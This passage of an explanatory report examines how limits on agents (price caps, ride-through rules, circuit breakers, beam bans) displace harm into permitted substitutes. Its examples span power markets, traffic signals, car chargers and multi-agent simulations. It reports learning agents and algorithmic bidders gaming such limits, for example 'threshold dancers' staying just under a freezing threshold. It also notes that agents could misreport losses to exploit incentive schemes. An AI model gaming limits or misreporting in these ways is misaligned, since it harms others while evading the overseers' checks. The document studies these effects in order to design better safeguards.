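Relays sometimes fail to trip when they should, or trip when they shouldn't. Engineers call either error a misoperation. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, explains that NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by total protection operations. ReliabilityFirst warns that a misoperation can make an event much more severe.

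In the most recent regional figure, WECC, which oversees reliability in western North America, counted 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6% in 2024 for the region of the Midwest Reliability Organization, which covers the middle of the continent. That was the region's lowest rate in six years, and the organisation expected a similar rate for 2025. The two figures cover different regions and periods, so neither gives a rate for the whole continent.

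Lowering these rates would remove one source of blackouts but would not have prevented the load losses in Virginia. In July 2024 the grid's relays cleared all six faults correctly, but the data centres' own protection disconnected them from the grid. Because data centres are customers, the NERC standards for grid protection do not apply to them. The grid could therefore suddenly lose thousands of megawatts of load even if its relays never misoperated.

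### Rules on staying connected

Ride-through is the ability to stay connected to the grid during a short disturbance. Some years ago, inverters often disconnected wind and solar plants during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019. Data centres, which draw power rather than generate it, now present the same problem.

NERC's first step was a level 3 alert, its highest level. NERC (2026) told its board that the alert would come out around 4 May 2026 and would list essential actions for grid companies. These actions would cover how to model, study, commission and operate computational loads, such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines, and the protection and control of those loads.

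On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computational loads and submit the first of them by 31 December. The most direct remedy for these events is a minimum requirement for riding through changes in voltage or frequency, but PJM reports that the first set of standards will not include one. It expects such requirements in 2027.

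A ride-through requirement restricts the protection itself by removing the option to disconnect within a certain range of voltage and time. The data centre must then bear more of the disturbance itself, and may need equipment that can tolerate it. If a rule required data centres to stay connected through any single drop of less than a tenth of a second, it would have covered each of the drops in July 2024. But a scheme that disconnects after the third drop would still comply with that rule, and this scheme caused most of the lasting loss.

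Grid operators could instead wait longer between rounds of attempts to reconnect a line. In this case there were three rounds, and leaving more than a minute between them would have kept a typical counter from reaching three. But longer waits would also keep a line out of service for longer after faults that clear by themselves, which would disadvantage everyone else who relies on it.

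## Harmful behaviour inside the limits of power markets, traffic signals and grids

The data centres that dropped off Virginia's grid each followed their own protection settings, and none stood to gain from the disturbance. Controllers that bid in power markets, time traffic lights or charge cars also work within fixed limits, but they are designed for goals such as profit or shorter queues. They may therefore find ways to meet those goals that harm others while staying within the limits. The evidence is best for power markets, because researchers can study real bids as well as simulated ones.

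### Selling less under a price cap

In many wholesale electricity markets, an operator collects offers for each hour and accepts the cheapest ones until they meet demand. Every successful seller receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. A price cap forbids offers above a certain price but leaves sellers free to decide how much capacity to offer. They can still withhold, which means keeping profitable capacity out of the market to raise the price.

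Suppose a seller has 500 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity that costs €20 per megawatt-hour to run. Its rivals have 400 MW that cost €30 and 200 MW that cost €60, and they offer all of it at cost. Customers need 850 MW, and the price cap is €100.

| | Seller offers 500 MW | Seller offers 440 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | €30 | €60 |
| Seller's profit per hour | €5,000 | €17,600 |
| Customers pay per hour | €25,500 | €51,000 |

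The seller loses the €600 it would have earned on the 60 MW it withholds but gains an extra €30 on each of the other 440 MW. Its rivals with the €30 plants also gain. Customers pay twice as much, although the price never comes near the cap.

A lower cap does not solve the problem. With a cap of €50, the owner of the €60 plants would lose money by running them, so only 840 MW would be offered. Some customers would go without power, the price would rise to the cap, and the seller would still make €13,200. Withholding raises the seller's profit unless the cap is below about €31, barely above the competitive price. That price changes from hour to hour with demand and costs, so no fixed cap could stay that close to it.

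The seller could also offer the 60 MW at €100, knowing that the operator would not need them at that price. Economists call this financial withholding. In physical withholding, the seller does not offer the capacity at all. A limit on how far each offer may exceed the seller's costs would prevent financial withholding but not physical withholding. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for learning controllers, includes a market with such a limit, in which five companies choose their markups.

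Contracts can remove the incentive to withhold output. Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025) explain in *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets* that generating companies sell much of their output months ahead at a fixed price. If the seller in the example had sold 440 MW this way, it would gain nothing from a higher market price, and withholding would lose it €600. But a company that has sold more than it produces in a given hour must buy the difference at the market price, so it gains from a low price and may run plants at a loss to push the price down.

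### California in 2000 and 2001

California's grid operator cut the price cap in its real-time market from $750 per megawatt-hour to $500 in July 2000 and $250 in August. Prices in the wider region stayed high, and in early 2001 the operator repeatedly had to impose rolling blackouts. A 2002 study by Joskow and Kahn, as described by Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues, found an "output gap" in 2000, meaning that plants had not produced power they could have sold profitably at the competitive price. The one supplier without significant signs of withholding had apparently sold most of its output in advance. Economists have disputed how much of the gap was deliberate, since plants also stand idle because of breakdowns and pollution limits.

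The cap also encouraged traders to move power out of the state. In memos from December 2000, lawyers for the trading company Enron described buying power in California at the $250 cap when it could sell for as much as $1,200 in the Pacific Northwest. They also described a scheme in which Enron sent power out of California and then sold it back to the state's grid operator. Exporting to escape the cap fits the definition of displacement better than withholding does, because withholding would have been profitable even without a cap. People devised these trades, so the trades are evidence about the incentives and not about learning controllers.

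### Field evidence from Germany and Australia

Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues looked for withholding by 40 coal, lignite and gas units in Germany from 2019 to 2024. They estimated how much each unit would have produced each hour if its owner had taken the market price as given. They then estimated how much the owner could have gained by changing the price, and checked whether units departed from this competitive output more often when the gain was larger.

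Each extra euro of net profit per megawatt withheld raised the probability of withholding by about 1%. In hours when plant owners gained from a low price, the probability that a unit ran at a loss rose by 0.3% with each extra euro. Companies do not publish their contract positions, so the estimated incentives are uncertain. Still, an error in estimating a plant's costs would not easily explain why it withheld power when its owner gained from a high price and ran at a loss when its owner gained from a low one. The study does not establish that software chose the bids.

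Software chooses most bids for large batteries in Australia. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) linked batteries to the companies that supply their bidding software and found that two systems, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, handle bidding for two-thirds of the battery capacity whose provider is known. Competing owners therefore often use the same program.

Eschenbaum tested whether a battery's bids serve only its owner. He took capacity that the battery had priced too high to sell, lowered its price until it would just sell, and recalculated the market outcome. Let $\Delta\pi_i$ be the resulting change in the battery's own profit and $\Delta\pi_j$ the change for each battery $j$ that uses the same software but has a different owner. The original bid makes sense if

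$$\Delta\pi_i+\lambda\sum_j\Delta\pi_j\le 0$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the other owners' profits. Suppose selling would have earned the battery $100 but cost the others $150. If $\lambda=0$, holding back was a mistake. If $\lambda=1$, it was the right choice, because selling would have lowered their combined profit by $50.

In the evening peak, the estimate of $\lambda$ was close to 1, but only where a provider ran more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Above about 70%, there were too few separate owners to test. Eschenbaum also formed 500 comparison groups of batteries from other providers, and none explained the bids as well as the group that shared software. He estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids stay the same.

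This is the opposite of a beam fight, because the bidders protect one another's profits at consumers' expense. It also passes a check that competition authorities rely on, which treats batteries with different owners as independent. But the comparison does not involve a price cap, so it does not show displacement. It is also impossible to tell from the bids alone whether the software learned this behaviour or its designers built it in.

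Market operators would struggle to spot such conduct themselves. As *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) notes, the main cost of running a conventional plant is fuel, which has a publicly known price. For a battery, the cost of selling now is the profit it could have made by selling later, so a battery owner who withholds power to raise the price can look the same as one who is waiting for a higher price in an hour.

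### Learning sellers in simulated markets

Simulations can show what sellers learn, because the researchers know the true costs. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained four sellers for 100,000 market rounds under a cap of €4,000 per megawatt-hour, at least 100 times the sellers' costs of €1 to €40. Each seller divided its capacity into 12 equal blocks and chose how steeply its price rose from block to block. With a cost of €20 and a slope of 100, for example, it would offer the first block at about €24 and the last at about €116. A steep slope therefore amounts to financial withholding of the last blocks.

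The researchers tested 18 markets that differed in demand, the spread of costs and whether power lines had limits. Prices were only modestly above the competitive level without line limits and much higher with them. This makes sense because total capacity was 157 MW and demand never exceeded 96 MW, so any three of the four sellers could replace the fourth unless the lines could not carry their power to customers.

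High prices can come from such bottlenecks or from tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices up without an agreement. To tell them apart, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked three suspicious markets and forced one seller to undercut the others. In the two markets with low demand, rivals seemed to punish the undercutter by cutting their prices, which reduced its profit, and later raised them again. When the researchers retrained the sellers with almost no memory or concern for future profit, the punishment disappeared but the bids stayed high, so collusion explains at most part of the high prices, even in these two markets. The third market showed no sign of punishment, and the bottlenecks alone could account for the price.

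The researchers chose the markets most likely to show collusion, so two out of three is not an estimate of how often it occurs. Training also used joint information about the market, although each seller later bid on its own. The researchers never varied the cap, so these runs don't test whether a lower one would have changed the sellers' behaviour.

*A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a more competitive outcome in a simulation with ten sellers. Prices fell during the first 200 training episodes and settled at $46 to $47. Retraining one seller at a time, while the others kept their policies, raised no seller's profit by more than 1.3%. The sellers were therefore close to an equilibrium, although an equilibrium price can still be well above cost.

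In a simpler test in the same paper, one learning seller faced a cap of 1,000 yuan and a rival that always offered ten blocks of 100 MW at prices from 20 to 65 yuan. Demand never exceeded the rival's 1,000 MW. Each time the learner raised the price one step, it lost 100 MW of sales. The rival's spare capacity kept the learner from ever pushing the price much above 65 yuan, far below the cap.

The learner's profit also depended on how the program kept bids within the rules. Profit stayed about 30% below the theoretical best with three common methods, including the projection that some shields use, but only about 3% below it with the paper's own method. A market rule can therefore look safe in a simulation only because the sellers have not learned to exploit it.

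### Payment for relieving congestion

To keep a power line from overloading, grid companies may pay plants or batteries to change their output. A seller can exploit this by planning to produce more than the line can carry and then taking payment to produce less, which is called increase–decrease gaming. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (2025) models it as a contest in which the seller announces its planned output and the grid company must then relieve the expected congestion.

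Researchers have proposed price caps as one remedy. Under a cap of €50 per megawatt-hour, a seller that announces 10 MW it never meant to produce can get up to €500 an hour for withdrawing them, or up to €1,000 if it announces 20 MW. As with withholding, the cap limits the price but not the quantity, so the seller can profit by changing the quantity. Other proposed remedies act on the quantity, for example by comparing announced output with past output.

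### Traffic signals

A conflict monitor is a device, separate from the signal controller, that switches a junction to flashing lights if two crossing streams of traffic get a green at the same time. Minimum and maximum green times narrow the controller's choices further. Meess, Gerner and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control Optimization*, propose a learning controller that cannot step outside these times. For each phase, a neural network outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the controller converts them into

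$$a_{\min}=T_{\min}+\sigma_1(T_{\max}-T_{\min}),\qquad a_{\max}=a_{\min}+\sigma_2(T_{\max}-a_{\min})$$

and rounds the results. If the permitted range is 10 to 60 seconds and the outputs are 0.2 and 0.5, the times are 20 and 40 seconds. The lights then change after 20 seconds if no more cars arrive, and after 40 in any case.

Meess and colleagues argue that these bounds guarantee a minimum level of performance, even in traffic conditions that are new to the controller. That minimum may still be too low for a side street. Suppose a main road and a side street both always have queues. During green, one car per second leaves the main road and one every two seconds leaves the side street. The main road gets its maximum green of 80 seconds, the side street gets its minimum of 10, and the two changeovers take 5 seconds each. Five cars leave the side street in each 100-second cycle, or 180 an hour.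 If 240 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 60 cars an hour.

The side street needs about 3.3 more seconds of green per cycle. Taking them from the main road would let through 60 more cars an hour on the side street but 120 fewer on the main road. A controller rewarded for each car it lets through would therefore keep the side street at its minimum green time.

A junction can also pass its queue to a neighbour. Suppose junction A sends 30 cars per cycle towards junction B, which can let only 20 through, and the road between them has room for 20. The queue at B grows by 10 cars per cycle and fills the road after two cycles. If A's reward depends only on its own queues, sending more cars counts as an improvement until then. Once the road is full, cars may stop inside junction A and block its cross traffic. Both junctions keep to their green times, and the conflict monitor does not act.

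These are calculations, not measurements, and Meess and colleagues' paper describes a concept without reporting results. To deal with the second problem, it proposes that neighbouring junctions share rewards and that each junction receive information about the roads leading out of it. The researchers planned to start with one junction and eventually coordinate more than 100 in the German city of Ingolstadt. A city that runs all its traffic lights can impose a common reward, which is much harder among competing power companies.

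### Car chargers and voltage control

Devices can overload a grid without competing. Suppose 100 homes share a transformer rated at 500 kilowatts, and each has a 7-kilowatt car charger that needs two hours a night. If electricity becomes cheaper at midnight and every charger starts then, they draw 700 kilowatts and overload the transformer, even though each charger is within its own limit. The same charging spread over eight hours would draw an average of 175 kilowatts.

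Rules in Great Britain require new home chargers to delay their start by a random time of up to ten minutes by default. This protects the wider grid from a sudden jump in demand, but it wouldn't help the transformer, because all 100 cars in the example would still be charging together from ten past twelve until two.

Chargers that respond to prices can move the peak instead of removing it. Suppose 60 of 100 chargers run in one hour and 40 in the next, and the busier hour costs more. If every charger switches to whichever hour was cheaper the night before, all 100 run in the second hour the next night, then all 100 in the first, and the peak keeps alternating. If only a tenth of those in the busier hour switch each night, each hour stays close to 50. The peak alternates in the first case because all the chargers respond at once to the previous night's prices, and their response changes the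 prices.

Voltage control can become unstable in a similar way. Solar inverters can lower the voltage when it is too high, with each inverter responding to what it measures locally. Suppose the voltage would be $d$ per cent too high without any response, and each of $n$ inverters reduces it by a fraction $k$ of the deviation it last measured. If they all respond at once, the deviation $e$ follows

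$$e_{t+1}=d-nk\,e_t$$

With $d=5$, $k=0.2$ and four inverters, the deviation goes from 5 to 1 to 4.2 and settles at about 2.8. With six, it goes from 5 to −1 to 6.2 to −2.4, and the swings keep growing until the inverters reach their limits. Each inverter follows the same rule in both cases, so testing one alone would not reveal the problem. Real inverters usually respond more gradually, which makes such swings less likely.

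The data centres in Virginia are a field example of such group effects, although their settings were fixed and not learned.

### The SWARM simulations

Limits on markets and devices mostly apply to physical quantities or prices. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested limits on something harder to measure, the quality of deals between AI agents. In their SWARM simulations, agents propose deals to one another, and a program scores each deal from −1 to 1 on signs such as task progress, rework and rejections by a checker. It converts the score $\hat v$ into an estimated probability that the deal was beneficial:

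$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat v}}$$

Toxicity is the average of $1-p$ over all accepted deals. A deal that scores 0.4 has a $p$ of 0.69, so its $1-p$ is 0.31. The researchers did not fit this curve to human judgements, so a toxicity of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of deals did harm. Welfare is the agents' total payoff after taxes and penalties.

Strict governance combined a 10% tax, random audits, reputations that decayed over time and a circuit breaker that froze any agent whose recent toxicity exceeded 0.35. Toxicity was 0.300, the same as in a baseline without governance, but welfare was 40.2% lower (108.5 compared with 181.4). Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that strict governance greatly reduced welfare and brought no safety benefit.

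That comparison is biased against the rules because the strict runs added a second opportunistic agent and one designed to do harm. They also used different payoffs. The researchers' tests of one rule at a time are more informative. The test here changes only the circuit breaker and keeps the agents and all the other strict rules the same.

| Agent frozen above | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
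| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

Compared with the loosest setting, a threshold of 0.35 cut toxicity by about 8% but also cut welfare by 26%. The strictest setting was worse on both measures. Audits made almost no difference, and higher taxes lowered welfare and slightly raised toxicity.

Most of the agents in these tests follow fixed scripts, so a tax reduces their payoff but doesn't lead them to behave better or look for a way around it. The clearest example is a test where agents paid for the harm their deals caused to others. As the share that each side paid rose from 0 to 1, welfare fell linearly from 262 to −68, and toxicity did not change. Part of this fall comes from how welfare is calculated, because the total leaves out the harm to others when agents pay nothing and counts it twice when both sides pay in full. In a related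 simulation, where the standard for accepting deals could adapt, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare more than doubled.

Another scenario included three "threshold dancers", agents programmed to stay just on the permitted side of the freezing limit. Toxicity rose to 0.353, and welfare, at 354.8, was the highest of any scenario. This is weak evidence that harm moves to just inside a limit, because the designers wrote that behaviour into the agents and there was no run with the same agents and no threshold. The settings are another reason for doubt, because the paper discusses a freezing limit of about 0.35 but lists 0.80 for this scenario, far above the measured toxicity.

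### Which gridworld assumptions hold

Experiments with beams rest on four assumptions that matter for conflict. The table compares them with the systems above.

| Gridworld assumption | Power markets | Traffic signals | Chargers and inverters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action disables a rival | Fails: a seller can shift prices or fill a line but cannot switch off a rival's plant | Mostly fails: a junction can block its neighbour with queues | Mostly fails: devices can together overload equipment that others need |
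| Agents learn at the same time | Holds in the simulations; unknown for the software in the field | Fails if training finishes in a simulator before use | Fails for fixed rules; may hold for chargers that adapt to prices |
| Reward comes from a contested resource | Partly holds: sellers compete for sales, but all gain from a high price | Depends on the reward the city chooses | Holds for limited grid capacity; inverters have no reward |
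| Nobody outside enforces rules | Fails: regulators can investigate and fine | Fails: the city can change or replace the controller | Fails: grid companies set rules, and relays disconnect equipment |

Power markets, traffic signals and grids have no close equivalent of the beam, so gridworld figures for how often agents attack are of little use to their designers. The effect of deleting the beam in the commons game doesn't carry over directly either, because attacks in that game kept harvesters away while the apples grew back. A power plant that withholds output during a shortage does nothing to replenish the supply, so a regulator who stops it does not remove a hidden benefit of that kind.

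The incentive to find a permitted substitute does carry over. It arises whenever a limit leaves the reward unchanged and there is another way to earn it, even without a beam or a rival that can be disabled. Power markets meet both conditions, and the German and Australian studies suggest that owners or their software respond to such incentives.

Outside enforcement makes open conflict less likely than in a gridworld, where only the victims can punish an attacker. But a regulator can punish only the harm it recognises, and a battery that withholds power can look as if it is sensibly saving it for later. Enforcement may therefore push controllers towards the harms that are hardest to detect, and gridworlds without an enforcer can't test this. In traffic and on local grids, a single authority often sets the controllers' objectives, so the experiments in which agents shared an objective and rarely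 used their beams are a better guide there than those with selfish learners.

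## Limiting effects instead of actions, and testing for displacement

An agent barred from one action may still be able to harm others in another way. A seller can withhold electricity under a price cap, and an agent that is banned from firing can still block a doorway. Instead of listing every such substitute, a designer can limit the effect on other agents, whatever action causes it. For example, the designer can guarantee each agent part of the supply, charge agents for the harm they do, or change the incentives that make harm worthwhile.

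### Guaranteed shares

Computer networks have used guaranteed shares for decades. If a router sends packets in order of arrival, a sender can get more of the link by flooding it. Suppose a link carries 100 packets per millisecond and four senders offer 10, 20, 50 and 80. The router has to drop some, and the largest sender gets about 50 through. If that sender offers 800, it gets about 91 through and leaves about 9 for the other three.

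Fair queueing prevents this by keeping a separate queue for each sender and serving the queues in turn. The standard version, which Demers, Keshav and Shenker described in 1989, approximates a router that sends one bit from each waiting queue per round. The four senders then get 10, 20, 35 and 35. A sender that offers 800 still gets 35 and only makes its own queue longer, so it gains nothing by flooding. A sender can still get a larger share by pretending to be several senders, because each false identity gets its own queue.

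In the commons game, a designer could divide the map into twelve plots and let each agent pick only in its own. An agent would then gain no apples by shooting a neighbour or by stripping a patch before a rival got there. Each agent would also have the same reason to leave apples for regrowth as the lone agent that Perolat and colleagues trained. The guarantee has to include access, because a plot inside the walled room is worthless to an agent that cannot get through the doorway.

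Strict reservation wastes capacity when needs differ. If buildings A and B each have 200 amperes of a 400-ampere cable, and A needs 300 while B needs 60, then 140 amperes stand idle even though A could use 100 of them. Fair queueing avoids this waste by lending unused capacity to whichever building needs it. But lending gives A a reason to knock B offline, because A is limited to 200 amperes when B needs its full share and would get 300 if B were offline.

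A designer could require B's consent for each loan and let B charge for it. A disabled building cannot consent, so A would gain nothing by attacking B. This keeps most of the benefit of lending if B's controller responds quickly enough and does not charge too much.

### Harm as a comparison

Where the supply is hard to divide, a designer can try to measure harm directly. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical account, in which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. They compare the action $a$ with a chosen default action $\bar a$, under the same circumstances:

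$$h(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ U(\bar a)-U(a)\}\big]$$

Here $U$ is the utility of the person affected. The maximum keeps a benefit in one case from cancelling a harm in another.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. The second treatment therefore has an expected harm of 0.1 compared with no treatment, while the first has an expected harm of zero.

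Researchers can't calculate this difference from outcome data alone, because they never observe the same patient both treated and untreated. They also need a causal model. A simulator provides one, since they can rerun an episode from the same state, with the same random numbers, and change only one agent's action.

In the doorway example, the definition gives a different result for each default. Suppose agent A stands in the doorway for a whole episode and B gets no apples. The other numbers in this table are invented.

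| Default for A | B's apples under the default | Harm done by blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away from the room | 40 | 40 |
| Enter and pick as fast as possible | 15 | 15 |
| Shoot B at the entrance | 0 | 0 |
| Stay where it is, already in the doorway | 0 | 0 |

The third default is what A did before the designer banned the beam. Blocking counts as harmless when measured against this default, so a designer who uses it cannot detect displacement. The fourth default treats "do nothing" as neutral at every step, which is dangerous because once A is in the doorway, staying there counts as doing nothing and moving aside would count as a favour to B.

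In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern judge outcomes against a default utility, a baseline level of wellbeing, to separate harming someone from merely failing to benefit them. If A could open a second entrance for B but doesn't, B gets fewer apples than it might have, but few people would call that harm. It doesn't count as harm under their definition if the default utility is B's ordinary harvest.

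How much harm blocking does still depends on the choice of default. If B's default is 20 apples, half of what the room produces, blocking does 20 apples' worth of harm, but if the default is zero, it does none. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern accept that reasonable people can disagree about the right default, and give euthanasia as an example. A designer who has already guaranteed each agent a share can use that share as the default, but has to justify the shares first.

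### Charging an agent for harm to others

A designer who can measure harm can include it in the agent's objective. Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from utility, where $h$ is the measured harm and $\lambda$ sets how averse the agent is to causing it. Their agent acts on behalf of the person it might harm, whereas a competing agent would have to subtract the harm it does to a rival from its own reward.

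Suppose A gets 30 apples by blocking B and 20 by sharing the room equally. With a default of 20 apples for B, blocking is worth $30-20\lambda$ to A, so A prefers to share once $\lambda$ is above 0.5. With a default of 15 apples, $\lambda$ must be above about 0.67. With a default of zero, no value of $\lambda$ makes A prefer to share.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues tested a related method for several agents in *Be Considerate* (2022). One agent's reward included an estimate of the future return that others in the environment could still expect. In gridworlds, the agent's behaviour shifted from self-centred to selfless as the weight on others' return increased. The method avoids having to list harmful actions, but it requires estimating what the others want and how well they can pursue it.

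A large weight can also suppress ordinary competition. If the default is that A stays away, picking any apple that B would have picked counts as harm. With $\lambda$ above 1, A would leave those apples alone. Two agents with the same penalty might each leave an apple for the other, so neither eats it. The SWARM simulations penalized harm but could not reveal such effects, because most of their agents followed fixed scripts.

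### Letting a designer set the incentives

Besides penalising harm, a designer can search for the reward changes that produce the best behaviour, which doesn't require defining harm. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) adds a term to each agent's reward, such as a road toll. A program picks the terms, lets simulated agents learn until their behaviour settles, scores the outcome against the designer's goal and then picks new terms. The score can include the cost of the incentives.

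In Braess's network, selfish drivers all used the middle link until the program learned to toll it. After 150 rounds on a network of 13 roads representing part of London, the program had found three roads to toll, and the drivers' total welfare rose. The drivers adapted to each toll, so these results include the effects of drivers switching roads. In another test, payments spread 2,000 simulated agents over a map in almost exactly the pattern the designer wanted.

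Mguni and colleagues assume that the designer knows the agents' own rewards or has a good approximation. Their proofs also cover only Markov potential games, in which there is a single function $\Phi$ such that whenever one agent changes its policy, its own gain equals the change in $\Phi$. Many congestion problems meet this condition, but a contest between a shooter and a dodging target does not. The shooter gains when both choose the same side and the target gains when they choose different sides, so one of them can always gain by switching. Each switch would have to raise $\Phi$, which is impossible because the agents keep returning to where they started.

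### Letting agents reward and penalise each other

Incentives can also come from the agents themselves. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called DRIVE. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that figure from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it calculated.

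In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player receives 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who exploits a cooperator receives 4 and the exploited player receives 0. A defector facing a cooperator reports 4, and the cooperator, which has been averaging 0, replies with −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. Cooperating is now always the better choice, since it yields 3 against a cooperator, where defecting yields 0, and 4 against a defector, where defecting yields 1.

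The researchers tested DRIVE in a version of the commons game with twelve agents and a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. The apples lasted longest with MATE, an older method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, and almost as long with DRIVE. The researchers then changed the size of all rewards during training. DRIVE still performed well, but MATE got worse under three of the four patterns of change.

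The methods ranked differently on the beam results. Under two of the patterns that hurt MATE, its agents still spent less time frozen than DRIVE's agents did. A designer who judged the methods only by time spent frozen would have preferred MATE under those two patterns, even though it had become worse at preserving the apples.

DRIVE depends on honest reports. In the example, a defector that doesn't report its 4 keeps it, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence brings no stable advantage because the agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. But they accept that no method based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never reports. False replies are also a problem, because an agent could exaggerate its losses to collect more if the exchange involved real payments.

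### Incentives that leave nobody worse off

Independent owners may refuse to join a scheme that costs them money. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, therefore design taxes and subsidies that add up to zero and leave every agent at least as well off as before. If $f_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff in the old equilibrium and $G$ is the rise in the group's total payoff, the agent ends up with

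$$V_i=f_i+\eta_i G$$

where the shares $\eta_i$ are zero or more and add up to 1. The scheme can work only if $G$ is not negative, since the regulator has no other money to compensate losers.

Economists call this condition individual rationality. It ensures that nobody ends up worse off than in the old equilibrium, so if that equilibrium is a fight, the aggressor keeps everything it gained by force. Suppose A earns 9 by attacking B, which earns 1, and each would earn 7 in peace. Peace raises the total from 10 to 14. If they split the gain equally, A gets 11 and B gets 3, so B has to pay A 4 to stop attacking.

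The guarantee also doesn't cover anyone who isn't a player. In a simulated market with four firms, the scheme raised prices by 8% to 30% while the firms' final payoffs stayed the same, but the calculation left out the buyers, who pay the higher prices. Yan and colleagues suggest that the scheme could help control inflation or deflation.

Favouring one agent can also backfire. When the regulator gives one agent's payoff much more weight than the others', the best permitted outcome may leave no gain to share, so every agent, including the favoured one, ends up with what it had before. This has been called the agent priority paradox.

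The method requires the regulator to know the agents' payoff functions, but not how quickly the agents respond to incentives. The guarantee that nobody loses applies only once behaviour has settled, so an agent could lose money before then and leave.

### Combining incentives with hard limits

There is a good case for combining incentives with hard limits, because a shield limits the damage from a badly chosen penalty, while a penalty can discourage behaviour that is hard to forbid by rule. In the earlier example, a hit gained an agent two extra apples and blocking gained one. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 0.8 apples for either. The agent goes on hitting, because a hit still nets 1.2 apples. If a shield also stops every hit, the worst the agent can do is block, for a net gain of 0.2. Raising the penalty to just over one apple then removes the motive for blocking too.

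The combination costs more than a shield alone because someone has to fund any subsidies, measure blocking and retrain the agents when the prices change. Agents can also manipulate it by misreporting their losses, which wouldn't get them around a simple ban because the designer has deleted the banned action. An owner who controls an agent's training can cancel out a change to its reward, so incentives between rival owners have to be real payments.

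### A test for displacement

A comparison of agents trained with and without a limit is fair only if both groups have the same map, rewards, learning method and amount of training, and train until their behaviour settles. The experimenter then stops the learning and records how often agents use the forbidden action, how much access they deny one another, how far they deplete the supply, how unequal their rewards are and how much they earn in total.

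Denied access is the hardest of these to measure. The experimenter could rerun each episode with one agent replaced by a default and count how many more apples the others get. The result depends on the default, so it would be sensible to use at least two, such as an absent agent and one that takes only its share. The comparison with an absent agent also counts apples lost to ordinary competition, which the other comparison excludes.

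A third group of agents, which learn without the limit and then face it with no further training, helps to explain any change. The figures below are invented, and "hoarding" means any permitted way of keeping others from the apples.

| Group | Apples lost to attacks | Apples lost to hoarding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Limit, no further training | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Limit, fully trained | 0 | 80 | 80 |

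A simple displacement ratio divides the rise in hoarding losses by the fall in attack losses:

$$D=\frac{80-20}{100-0}=0.6$$

In this illustration, 60% of the harm from attacks was displaced. The total loss fell by a third, from 120 apples to 80. An experimenter who skipped the retraining would have reported a 71% fall. The third group also shows that the limit itself accounted for 15 of the 60 extra apples lost to hoarding, perhaps because agents could no longer drive off a hoarder. What agents learned afterwards accounted for the other 45.

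A ratio of 0 means no displacement, and 1 means that hoarding replaced all of the harm from attacks that the limit prevented. Above 1, the limit increased total harm, and below 0, it reduced hoarding as well. The ratio is meaningless if attacks did not fall, and unreliable if they fell only slightly. Estimating it also requires repeated training runs. If hoarding losses under the limit varied between 60 and 100 from run to run, the ratio would vary between 0.4 and 0.8.

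The ratio can also look good when everyone is worse off. If agents strip the map of apples halfway through an episode, hoarding losses fall because nobody can hoard apples in the second half. The experimenter should therefore report depletion and total reward next to the ratio. Losses to outsiders, such as buyers in a power market, need a separate measure.

### What published studies leave out

None of the studies discussed here follows this design in full. Perolat and colleagues came closest, with runs with and without the beam, but they did not show which agents kept others from the apples. Most work on harm budgets and shields uses teams with a shared goal, whose members would not benefit from hoarding. The sellers in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's study had a motive to withhold power, but the price cap was fixed. The drivers in Oesterle and colleagues' study of road closures only chose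 routes and could not obstruct one another.

Altmann and colleagues reported total reward, equality, sustainability and peace separately, which covers most of the measurements. But they did not measure denied access, and their agents always had the beam. Their code is public, so another team could train the same twelve agents with the beam disabled and also measure denied access.
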